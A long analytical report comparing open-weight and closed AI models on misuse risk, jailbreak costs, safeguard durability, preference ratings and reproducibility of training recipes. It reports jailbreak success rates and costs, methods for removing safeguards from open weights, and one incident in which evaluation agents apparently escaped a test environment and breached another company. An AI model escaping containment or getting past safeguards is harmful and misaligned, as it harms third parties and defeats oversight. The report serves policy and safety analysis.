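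Under GLM-5.3's licence, a company that wants to offer the model to others needs a security review only if its annual revenue exceeds $10 billion, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Most hosting companies are far smaller than that, so they need no review. A careful host could still be safer than a careless developer, so anyone choosing a service needs to look at the host as well as the model.

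The evidence on determined misusers comes partly from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Fasano and colleagues used three techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated tests, succeeding between 64% and 100% of the time. They report that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. But according to Vonk's account of the tests, only one of the techniques could be tried on Claude, because the other two need access that Anthropic's interface doesn't allow. That technique worked on GLM-5.3 64% of the time, and Claude refused. The results are good evidence that controlling access prevents misuse, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's safety training is better.

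*State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies of UK AISI, gives an estimate from outside the labs. UK AISI found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

How much this helps real attackers is less certain. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that running a capable model privately removes the friction that had held attackers back. An analyst at the security firm Halcyon told Axios that criminals who used to buy jailbreaks and stolen account keys could now run GLM-5.2 themselves. But another researcher in the same article said that much of the AI-made malware seen so far isn't very good, because few attackers have the skill to use these models at scale. Models of this size also need data-centre hardware, though attackers can rent it.

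### Closed safeguards fail too

A closed interface offers no protection if the safeguards behind it are weak. FAR.AI compared four closed models by recombining parts of known jailbreaks and sending several hundred thousand prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

Someone with the same tools could find an attack on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. For Grok, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every area tested.

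Even the estimate of more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is no guarantee, because it applies to one set of tools used with little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Davies reports that UK AISI broke every system it tested, open or closed.

A misuser will also look for the available model with the weakest safeguards. If Grok 4.5 will help for $58, Claude's safeguards don't prevent the harm, and the open-weight model adds less danger than a comparison with Claude alone would suggest. It still adds some danger, because xAI can fix Grok's safeguards.

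FAR.AI says that defences already exist for every weakness it found and that other companies were using them. As an example of how fast a developer can improve, Davies says that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Z.ai could make the same improvements to its own service and to future models, but people who had already downloaded the old weights could keep using them. Being able to repair a closed model is an advantage only if the company does it, and FAR.AI's results suggest that some companies had been slow to do so.

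### Can open developers make safeguards last?

Open developers can't rely on controlling access, so they have to make the weights themselves less dangerous, help honest users add protection, or decide more carefully what to release.

**Filtering pretraining data** means removing dangerous material before the model can learn it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters by removing text related to biological threats from their training data. This did not harm the models' other abilities. The filtered models still lacked the removed knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and they resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added in post-training. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

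Filtering pretraining data is better at keeping facts from a model than at preventing it from learning skills through practice. For example, Z.ai states that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. In Z.ai's own tests, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the company says the model's cyber ability developed faster than expected. Removing texts about hacking from pretraining might not have prevented this, since finding flaws in code draws on general programming skill.

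**Tamper-resistant training** tries to make safeguards survive attempts to train them away. The developer simulates such attempts during training and adjusts the weights so that the attempts fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reports safeguards that held through hundreds of steps of further training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) then re-examined this defence and another, and found that small changes to the test conditions could make them fail. A developer has to anticipate every kind of tampering before release, because an attacker can take months to find one that works. On current evidence, tamper-resistant training is the least dependable of the options.

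**Open classifiers** let a host add some of the safeguards that a downloaded model lacks. The Next Web describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral reports that it matches models seven times its size. A company that runs GLM-5.3 for its employees or customers could put Shieldstral in front of it at little cost. This could narrow the gap with closed services for ordinary use, but it would not stop misusers, who can leave the classifier out.

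**Worst-case testing** estimates how dangerous a model could become, on the assumption that some people will modify it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI deliberately made copies of gpt-oss more dangerous, and that these copies were still less capable than its closed model o3 in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology but did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release the weights.

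OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is a better guide to the risk of release than a refusal test, because the result doesn't depend on safeguards that people can remove. CAISI, which left the trained refusals in place, describes its own safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse a model. But OpenAI's test only measured what its staff managed to get out of gpt-oss in 2025, and later training methods or better tools might get more out of the same weights. The test also protects people only if the developer is willing to withhold a model that fails.

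**Delayed release** gives the developer and selected partners time before everyone gets the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety tests. eWeek reports that Z.ai restricted sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners during that time. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before.

There is little public evidence of what the two weeks achieved. The model card gives scores on 16 capability benchmarks but no safety results. Modified versions appeared online within days of the release, according to Vonk. Anthropic described the model as having no meaningful safeguards. That could be true even if Z.ai had worked hard on the model's refusals, because the refusals didn't last.

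The delay also didn't cover the whole model family. While Z.ai was still withholding the main model's weights, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that the company had already released those of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. Vonk says Flash later turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack for one of Anthropic's researchers, with 20 minutes of human attention.

Two weeks is also short compared with the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks, a gap that AISI regards as time for defenders to prepare. A delay is most useful when someone uses it to fix specific flaws the model has found. Axios notes that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

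### Do open weights help defenders?

There is a case for openness even if downloaded models are easy to misuse. AISI lists several benefits, including that organisations can run a model without sending data to its developer, and that the developer can't change or withdraw a version they depend on. Some safety research, including work by AISI's Model Transparency team, also requires access to the weights. Researchers can't learn how a model represents a harmful request, or whether a safeguard survives further training, by sending prompts to a closed service.

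System-level safeguards can also block defenders. Axios reports that when OpenAI's evaluation agents escaped their test environment and breached Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on US frontier models had blocked its requests. Investigating an attack can involve the same code and questions as carrying one out, so a classifier that processes only the text may block both. Defenders can avoid this by using open-weight models, which they can run without a provider's approval.

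Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have the same tools as large companies. It says its GLM models have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, more than 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

One reply is that defenders can get many of these benefits without public weights. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders given Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. We can't use the two totals to rank the approaches, because the defenders searched different software and probably put in different amounts of effort. But Glasswing shows that restricted access can support large-scale defensive work. Z.ai's offer to scan maintainers' code for bugs would also work if the weights stayed private.

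A drawback of restricted access is that a company has to decide who counts as a defender. Hugging Face's experience suggests that even a well-known organisation can be refused help it urgently needs. Approving more organisations in advance would reduce that problem. It would not help researchers who need the weights themselves, though a less capable open model may be enough for many of their experiments.

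SaferAI's Papadatos doubts that defenders can adapt as fast as attackers, and objects to publishing dangerous capabilities at all. After finding a flaw, defenders have to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine without the fix. Open weights help most with finding flaws, so their benefit to defenders depends heavily on how quickly the fixes follow.

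## Do users notice a gap that benchmarks miss?

In blind comparisons of chat answers, people can be expected to prefer the best closed model to the best open-weight one about 56% of the time. Some evidence points to a larger gap in long coding sessions, but that evidence is harder to interpret because people at work usually judge a model together with the software around it.

### How blind votes become a rating

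The largest public collection of human preferences comes from Arena (formerly LMArena), the successor to Chatbot Arena. Visitors still choose between two anonymous answers and learn the models' names only after voting (Sacra). By 22 November 2026, Arena had 9.2 million votes on 427 text models (Arena, 2026).

The ratings use the Bradley-Terry model, according to Contrary Research. This is the formula that turns comparisons into rewards in RLHF, on a different scale:

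P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate for each model, and a 100-point lead predicts 64% for the leader. The ratings are the ones that best fit all the votes, so they allow a comparison even between two models that have rarely been paired in a vote.

In mid-November, Google's closed Gemini 4 Carbon had 1526 points on Arena, and the highest-rated open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had 1487. The 39-point gap predicts that Gemini would win 56% of the time, or 54% to 57% allowing for the margins of error. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which does better on benchmarks, had 1485 points from about 4,000 votes.

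The same table still rates older models, so it can give a rough history:

| Date | Open-weight model | Closed rival | Gap | Predicted win rate for the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, 1336 | GPT-4o, 1346 | 10 | 51% |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 1398 | o1, 1402 | 4 | 51% |
| February 2026 | GLM-5, 1457 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1503 | 46 | 57% |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3, 1487 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1526 | 39 | 56% |

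The first three rivals were prominent at the time but may not have been the highest rated, so the real early gaps could be larger than shown. Still, there is no sign here that open models have been catching up since early 2025.

The gap looks much larger when it is converted into months. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and still has a higher chat rating than every open-weight model. By this measure, Kimi K3 was at least five months behind when it launched in July, compared with about three months on the index Raschka used. But Opus 4.6's 16-point lead over Kimi K3 predicts a win rate of only 52%. The top chat ratings have barely moved since February, so a difference that few users would notice can correspond to many months.

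These gaps are between finished models, but two pairs in the table share a base model and so give some evidence about the recipes. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scores 1286 points with Ai2's published Tülu 3 recipe and 1293 with Meta's private one, a difference well within the margin of error. This is useful support for Ai2's own finding that the two recipes were about equally good, because Ai2 didn't choose the prompts or the voters. INTELLECT-3 scores 17 points below Z.ai's version of the same base model. Neither pair includes a recipe from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

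Fully open models are much further behind. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct has 1329 points, so Gemini 4 Carbon should beat it 76% of the time. Much of that gap probably comes from size, because Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B, which has about as many parameters as Olmo, is only 18 points above it.

### Why votes can mislead

Voters notice length, formatting and confidence more easily than factual errors, which helped the ChatGPT imitations in Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 study earn high ratings. Arena can estimate how much length and formatting affect votes by including them in its rating formula. The adjustment is imperfect, since some answers are longer because they are more complete. In July 2026, Arena also launched a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy. Replacing the voters with AI judges would introduce a different bias, because Arena found that such judges pick their own answers 70%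 more often than people pick those answers.

A small gap in chat ratings is weak evidence of a small gap in capability. Arena presents its text ranking as a test of everyday chat, and many everyday questions are too easy to separate strong models. For example, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's flagship, has 1502 points, one fewer than Opus 4.6, and Kimi K3 is level with OpenAI's highest-rated model.

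Arena (2026) classes about a third of the votes under software and IT, so the prompts are not all casual. Short conversations are a bigger limitation, since only 15% of Kimi K3's votes come from chats with more than one turn. A few extra turns don't clearly widen the gap. In the multi-turn chats, Arena puts Kimi K3 15 points behind Anthropic's best model, compared with 20 overall. Google's leading model is 62 points ahead of Kimi K3 in those chats, but its rating has a margin of error of 25 points because it rests on 605 votes.

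Some developers have also had more chances to prepare for Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose to publish only their best result. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. They also found that training on such data could more than double a model's score on a related test.

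LMArena replied that any developer could submit models for testing before release, and that the paper undercounted open models. It also objected that the training result came from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of prompts scored by an AI judge, rather than from human votes.

If a lab privately tested 27 equally good variants and each rating had a margin of ±10 points, the luckiest would look roughly 10 points better than it was. New votes after release should remove that luck, but not a real advantage from choosing the variant that voters like best, which may not be the most capable one. Private testing doesn't always favour closed labs, as Llama 4 was an open-weight family.

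### What happens in longer work?

Voters can rank an open model higher than benchmarks do. Coutures, Drew and Holmes report in *What the New Kimi K3 Model Really Means* that Kimi K3 topped an Arena coding ranking at its launch, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Mozilla identifies this as the ranking for website and interface code. Voters compare two working pages, so their votes reflect the finished product but not the work of fixing it.

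Arena's agent ranking comes closer to that. People bring their own work, and Arena (2026) randomly assigns a model to each session inside the same agent software. Its original method estimates a model's effect as

effect of model *m* = average outcome with *m* − average outcome across all models

The outcomes include whether users approve the result, whether they praise or complain, and whether the agent accepts corrections. Others are technical failures, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. Random assignment matters because people who choose Claude may have harder tasks, or more patience, than people who choose GLM. The sessions are long. In one week they averaged 16.5 tool calls, and about 32% ended with at least 128,000 tokens of input.

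By 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) had data from 1.79 million sessions with 49 models. Claude Opus 5 scored 12.2% above the average. GLM-5.2 scored 6.7% above it, close to the 6.9% for Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier than GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI also found a four-month lag on short cyber tasks, and the average lag on Epoch AI's general index is about the same. In this case, the data from real work didn't show a gap that the benchmarks had missed.

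The November data give a different impression. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covers 1.06 million sessions and 69 entries. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI hold the first 15 places, while Kimi K3.1 Pro is 24th. Claude Fable 5.1, which it had matched on Raschka's index, is 10th. This looks like a gap that the general benchmark missed, but there are reasons for caution:

- Kimi K3.1 Pro was still a new model, so its position may change as sessions accumulate.
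- Some models appear twice with different settings, which pushes Kimi down the list.
- Coding is one skill. On a private test of knowledge work in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 were level.

The index points are also not vote ratings, so the win-rate formula doesn't apply to them.

Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on GDPval-AA, which covers professional work. If the scale works like Arena's, that lead would predict a 63% win rate for Fable 5. The lead is larger than any closed model's over Kimi K3 in everyday chat. Mozilla warns that vendors ran most of the comparisons in that part of its report, and it doesn't give the number of judgements.

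### Are open models less robust in long sessions?

Lambert thinks users do notice a gap that benchmarks miss. In April 2026 he wrote that people who use open models can notice weaknesses with long contexts, and have to reset an agent's context more often than with Claude or OpenAI's Codex. Users usually reset an agent when its output becomes confused or its context is full. This clears its working history, so they have to explain the task again. He also considers the leading open models strong and much closer to closed ones than many experts had expected.

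Lambert tests models for a living, but this is his expert judgement rather than a measurement. It deserves some weight because he is a prominent advocate of open models and has little reason to invent the problem. However, he knew which model he was using, and Claude Code and Codex are complete products that may manage context better.

One published result fits his account. Mozilla reports that the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% at finding several pieces of information in a million-token text, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Retrieval is only part of what an agent needs in a long session, and two models can't represent all closed and open models.

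Cloutier and colleagues describe a similar preference at SemiAnalysis. Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on the firm's own set of benchmarks, yet the firm's staff still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's products and largely to benchmarks being an imperfect guide to real work. They had earlier seen GPT-5.2 score higher than Claude Opus 4.5 without being better to use. Both of those models are closed, so open-weight models aren't the only ones that can score well and still disappoint users.

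The software around a model, which researchers call a harness, gives the model tools, manages its context and determines when it stops. *How good is your harness?* separates the effect of the harness from that of the model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and finds that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model. Some harnesses also work better with particular models.

Vats and Golev found smaller differences in success in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Changing the harness altered a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Arena's test of 21 combinations also found that costs can differ greatly where success rates are similar. The estimates probably differ because a public leaderboard includes a wider range of harnesses than these smaller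 experiments. Even 8 points could hide or double a typical gap between models, and a user would notice an agent that took many times as long.

### What does usage show?

Open models do very well in some traffic data. OpenRouter is a service that lets developers send requests to many models. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek ended Google's 51-week lead in weekly requests there on 3 August 2026, becoming the first open-model developer to rank first. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in August had open weights. Cloutier and colleagues report that the hosting company Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume OpenAI's developer interface handled at the end of March.

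These figures don't measure shares of the whole market. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to switch between models easily, and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from Anthropic. The Fireworks comparison is between two different months. A model's share of tokens can also differ from its share of spending. If open models handled 80% of the tokens at a tenth of closed models' price, they would receive only 29% of the spending.

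Price alone could explain much of the demand for open models. In Mozilla's September figures, the best open model was three index points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. The price difference per task can be far larger. In Arena's agent data from August, the median task cost $1.78 with Claude Opus 5 and $0.21 with GLM-5.2. A company that switches to GLM-5.2 may have noticed that it is worse and decided that the better model isn't worth over eight times the price.

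Several other things affect the choice:

- An open-weight model can run on a company's own computers, which keeps its data private.
- A well-designed product can make a model more useful, as SemiAnalysis found with Claude Code.
- Many companies set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough, according to Lambert. He expects habit and customer relationships to protect closed labs too if coding ability levels off.
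- Hosting quality varies. Lambert notes that some odd behaviour in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 may have come from errors in the company's own service.
- Buyers need to trust the developer or host. Mozilla says closed services usually come with security certification, support for health-privacy rules and an option not to retain data.

Mozilla's survey with the research firm SlashData suggests that infrastructure costs and security, privacy or compliance concerns matter more than quality to many developers. Of the 1,411 respondents, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. When asked about the challenges of open models, 27% named infrastructure costs, 26% security, privacy or compliance, and 17% poor performance. Open models were also 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production, which Mozilla attributes to tooling rather than capability. Mozilla campaigns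 for open AI, so it has a stake in that explanation, and developers may not always know whether a failure came from the model or their own set-up.

### Separating the model from the product

A convincing test would put an open and a closed model behind the same interface, hide their names and assign them at random to people doing their normal work. Both models would need the same tools and token limits, and the tester would need to check that the open model's host was running it properly. A company such as Cursor, which has its own editor and a model built on an open one, is well placed to run this test.

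A single harness might suit one of the models better, so the tester would need to run both models in two harnesses and see whether the same model wins in each. Changing only the harness would also measure the product's contribution. For a simple blind vote, about 600 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 56%, so a large company could run the test on its own staff.

Arena could test Lambert's observation by comparing models in long and short sessions, but the model itself affects how long a session lasts. A weak model may lengthen a session because the user has to correct it, or shorten it because the user gives up. A better test would sort tasks by expected length before assigning a model, then count completed tasks, corrections and context resets. If, in the same harness, open models matched closed ones on the short tasks but needed more resets on the long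 ones, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the product.

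## What have open projects been unable to reproduce?

Open projects' recipes for software agents still fall short of the best closed models, and no open project has expert data or live user feedback on a closed lab's scale. Open projects have reproduced preference tuning, as well as reinforcement learning for competition maths at about the level that closed labs had reached by early 2025. It isn't clear how close public recipes for safety or character are, because nobody has directly compared one with a closed lab's.

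### A standard for "reproduced"

An ingredient should count as reproduced only if a public recipe includes it, outsiders can rerun that recipe, and the resulting model reaches a score published for a closed model or a private recipe. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the index that Raschka used, which shows that another company could build such a model. It doesn't meet this standard, though, because others couldn't repeat the work without Moonshot's full data and recipe.

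Closed models also make poor targets because developers change and retire them. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that promises lasting access to old versions, so a team could spend a year trying to match a model and then find that nobody can still run the original. A private recipe for a downloadable model, such as Meta's for Llama 3.1, is a better target because anyone can test the model again.

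### Fully open models against open-weight ones

Fully open models trail both the best open-weight models and the closed ones, though the gap is small at some sizes. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Olmo 3.1, which Ai2 announced on 12 December 2025, with two of Alibaba's open-weight models of the same size. Ai2 tested all three.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 VL 32B |
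|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 78.8 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 80.1 | 88.3 | 96.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v3) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 84.8 |
| Exact instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 55.1 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 67.4 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 75.6 | 80.9 |

Across Ai2's 16 capability tests, Olmo averages 0.8 points higher than Qwen 3 32B, but that lead comes entirely from IFBench. On the other 15 tests, Olmo averages 1.2 points lower. Lambert argues against averaging across Ai2's tests because an average can hide one dramatically different result. Olmo averages 1.9 points lower than Qwen 3 VL. The ten-point gap on GPQA is too large to be noise, since repeated runs of that test typically varied by about 1.5 points.

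These figures don't show whether Olmo's post-training recipe is worse than Alibaba's, because Alibaba hasn't released the base model for Qwen 3 32B. Ai2 trained Olmo on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3, which could explain its weakness on knowledge and science. Alibaba did release the base for the older Qwen 2.5 32B, which beats Olmo's base on maths (64.7 to 61.9) and code (48.3 to 39.7). So Ai2's recipe seems to greatly improve a fairly weak base.

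Other fully open models of this kind are no better overall. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, scores 64.0 on GPQA, higher than Olmo, but only 70.3 on AIME 2025. Ai2 limited every model to 32,000 tokens, while K2-V2's developers normally allow it 128,000, so these scores may understate its ability.

NVIDIA has published data for much larger models. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports accuracy on par with GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5. The model scores within a point of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has a similar number of active parameters, on LiveCodeBench (89.0 against 89.8) and on a test of olympiad maths (88.6 against 88.0). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it scores well below DeepSeek (26.7 against 34.5).

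Nemotron 3 Ultra may not be fully open. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company promised to release more than 10 trillion tokens of data for the whole model family, while Ultra alone trained on 20 trillion. Developers often train on good data more than once, so these figures don't show how much is missing. But the Ultra recipe uses an internal proprietary dataset, search questions prepared with data vendors, and an internal system for testing GPU code. An outsider could probably rerun most, but not all, of the training.

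Some of the newest fully open models are much smaller. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with checkpoints saved throughout training, so researchers can try different recipes from the same starting point. This helps them study how training works, but models this small can't show whether a public recipe would match a closed one at the frontier.

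### Reasoning after o1 and R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 but not its training data. Hugging Face's Open-R1 and ByteDance's DAPO were early attempts to supply what was missing. But according to Ai2, the leading public work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) still started from open-weight base models whose pretraining data was secret. If that data included the test questions, even rewards unrelated to the right answer can raise a model's score as much as correct rewards do. A higher score is then weak evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model to reason.

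Olmo 3 lets researchers check for this problem. For a group of smaller models called RL-Zero, Ai2 applied reinforcement learning directly to its own base model and removed practice problems that overlapped with the pretraining data. Anyone can inspect both datasets.

Ai2 trained its larger reasoning model in three stages. It first used SFT on reasoning written by other models, which brought the score on AIME 2025 to 66.2. DPO raised the score to 70.7, and about five days of RLVR raised it to 72.5. Ai2 then continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and the score reached 78.1. The extension used

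224 × 21 × 24 = 112,896 GPU hours

or about $226,000 at Ai2's price of $2 an hour. The 56 days of training behind the original version, on 1,024 GPUs, cost about $2.75 million at the same price, including pretraining. The extra reinforcement learning also raised IFBench from 47.6 to 68.1, but AlpacaEval fell from 74.2 to 69.1, the same score as after SFT.

On AIME 2024, Olmo 3.1 scored 80.6, compared with DeepSeek's published 79.8 for R1, which had been roughly level with OpenAI's o1. These scores are best treated as a tie, because the test set-up alone can change a score by two points. R1's 32-billion-parameter distilled version scored 72.6 in DeepSeek's tests and 70.3 in Ai2's. A public recipe has therefore matched the first reasoning models in competition maths. Olmo 3.1 did so almost 11 months after R1, though another public recipe may have done so sooner.

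Open projects fall short in breadth. Olmo's GPQA score rose only from 55.7 after SFT to 56.7 at the end of post-training, according to Ai2's stage-by-stage results. The comparison also doesn't cover closed reasoning models released since o1, which were developed with much more time and compute.

### Training a software agent

Open projects no longer have to build their own infrastructure for this. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes NVIDIA's first attempt to scale up reinforcement learning, for which the company published both its training software and a tool for running many RL environments at once. It used a longer version of the process for Nemotron 3 Ultra's software skills, as *Nemotron 3 Ultra* explains:

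1. **Collect transcripts.** Two open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Coder, tried to fix issues from public collections of GitHub problems. NVIDIA discarded transcripts that showed bad habits, such as editing code without ever running the tests.
2. **Train the main model.** It imitated the transcripts, along with data for other skills, and then went through RLVR on every kind of task at once.
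3. **Train a software specialist.** A separate copy of the base learned from agent transcripts, then from single steps, and finally from whole tasks of up to 200 turns. It earned a reward only if its fix passed hidden tests.
4. **Merge.** The main model learned from more than ten specialists, including the software one.

A model could easily cheat on the whole tasks when the repository's history contained the real fix. To prevent this, NVIDIA deleted all changes made after the issue arose and blocked commands that could download them again.

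Merging works much as it did for DeepSeek V4, with the specialist scoring each token that the main model writes:

A = ln p_specialist − ln p_main

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 40% and the main model gives it 10%, A is ln 4, or about 1.39, and training makes that token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, A is −1.39 and training makes the token less likely. The main model therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas an ordinary software task gives it one reward at the end.

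| Test | After SFT | After RLVR | After two rounds of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 |
| Customer service with tools (TauBench Telecom) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 92.9 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 |
| Professional work (GDPval) | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 |

Bug fixing improved least after SFT, probably because training on the transcripts had already given the model most of its ability. The final score of 71.7 is close to the 75.3 that CAISI measured for GLM-5.2, but more than 15 points below Claude Opus 4.8's 87.1. NVIDIA and CAISI used different set-ups. That could explain part of the shortfall, since Moonshot's and Cursor's scores for Kimi K2.5 on a related test differed by eight points.

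Compute is one likely reason for the rest. Each update in the general RLVR stage used 8,192 attempts of up to 64,000 tokens each. Under the cost assumptions used earlier for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an update would cost at most about $1,200, excluding the computers the agents work on. NVIDIA also mostly used single steps when it merged the agent specialists, because whole tasks take long enough to hold up the rest of the training. It lists better use of whole tasks as an open problem.

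The recipe also depends on other companies' secrets. One of the models that generated NVIDIA's transcripts came from MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. A team that reran the recipe couldn't find out where that model's skill came from.

Simulation may make agent training cheaper. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published on 1 December 2026, presents a 4-billion-parameter research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments. Ai2 released the agent's code and data, and a framework that generates new environments automatically. The method may not work for large software projects, which are harder to simulate than web research.

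### Giving a model a character

Character training shapes an assistant's manner and apparent values, such as how curious, blunt or caring it is. Anthropic and OpenAI both do it but haven't disclosed their full methods. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open Character Training*. One of the four researchers works at Anthropic.

The researchers wrote a constitution for each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. Each constitution has about ten first-person statements, such as a promise to use gentle humour. In the first stage of training, an open-weight model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts while following the constitution, and the student model was trained with DPO to prefer those answers to its own. In the second, the student wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself,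 and SFT on this material strengthened the character further.

The researchers used modest compute, training small add-on sets of weights for three student models of 4 to 8 billion parameters instead of the full models.

To see whether the character had changed, the researchers offered a model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge then guessed the choice from the reply. The guesses from 25,000 replies were used to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three students' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution, so three quite different models had acquired similar characters.

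The reflections made the character more persistent. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual tone and the trained model wrote the second. A classifier then tried to identify the intended character from the second reply. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 0.79 out of 1 after DPO alone and 0.95 after both stages.

Some of this evidence is circular, as Maiya and colleagues acknowledge, because GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the preferred answers and judged which trained models were more coherent. They report no notable loss of ability except with the malicious character, but Qwen 2.5's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to about 47.5 with both of the benign characters they tested, far outside the margin of error.

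The bigger limitation is that they had no result from a closed pipeline to aim for. They compared their models with prompting and with steering (adjusting a model's internal activity as it runs), but not with Claude or ChatGPT, so we don't know how far their models fall short of those.

Later work has added more of the stages that closed labs use. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trains OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on documents about a constitution, then on answers that follow it, and finally with 60 steps of reinforcement learning. Part of this follows a method Anthropic published, but Claude models wrote the documents and questions and supplied the reward, so nobody could rerun it exactly once Anthropic retired those models. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes scripts and commands for rerunning every stage and uses an open-weight model to revise its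 training answers, but it still relies on Claude to judge the results. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) extends the approach to how agents handle risk.

### Which ingredients are missing?

In this table, "partly reproduced" means that a public recipe exists but falls short of closed results. "Not reproduced" means that no public recipe uses the ingredient on a comparable scale, and "unknown" means that public recipes exist but nobody has compared them with a closed one.

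| Ingredient | Status | Main barrier | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning | Reproduced | None for general chat | AI labels are cheap and work well | Tülu 3 matched Meta's private recipe on the same base |
| RLVR | Reproduced for maths, at the level of early 2025 | Money | Longer runs keep raising some scores | Olmo 3.1 scored 80.6 on AIME 2024, and R1 scored 79.8 |
| Large-scale agent RL | Partly reproduced | Money | Whole tasks are slow and expensive to run | Nemotron 3 Ultra trails Opus 4.8 by 15 points on SWE-bench Verified |
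| Expert human data | Not reproduced, and not tried at full scale | Money | Specialists can cost hundreds of dollars an hour | NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 has 40,476 comparisons and no legal or medical specialists |
| Live user feedback | Not reproduced, despite several attempts | Access to users | Developers can't see how people use downloaded weights | NVIDIA had a language model play the user in its chat data |
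| Safety iteration | Unknown | Secrecy | Closed results usually include filters | CAISI left closed models' filters on in its safety tests |
| Character | Unknown | Secrecy | Closed labs keep their full methods private | Maiya and colleagues had no closed result to compare with |

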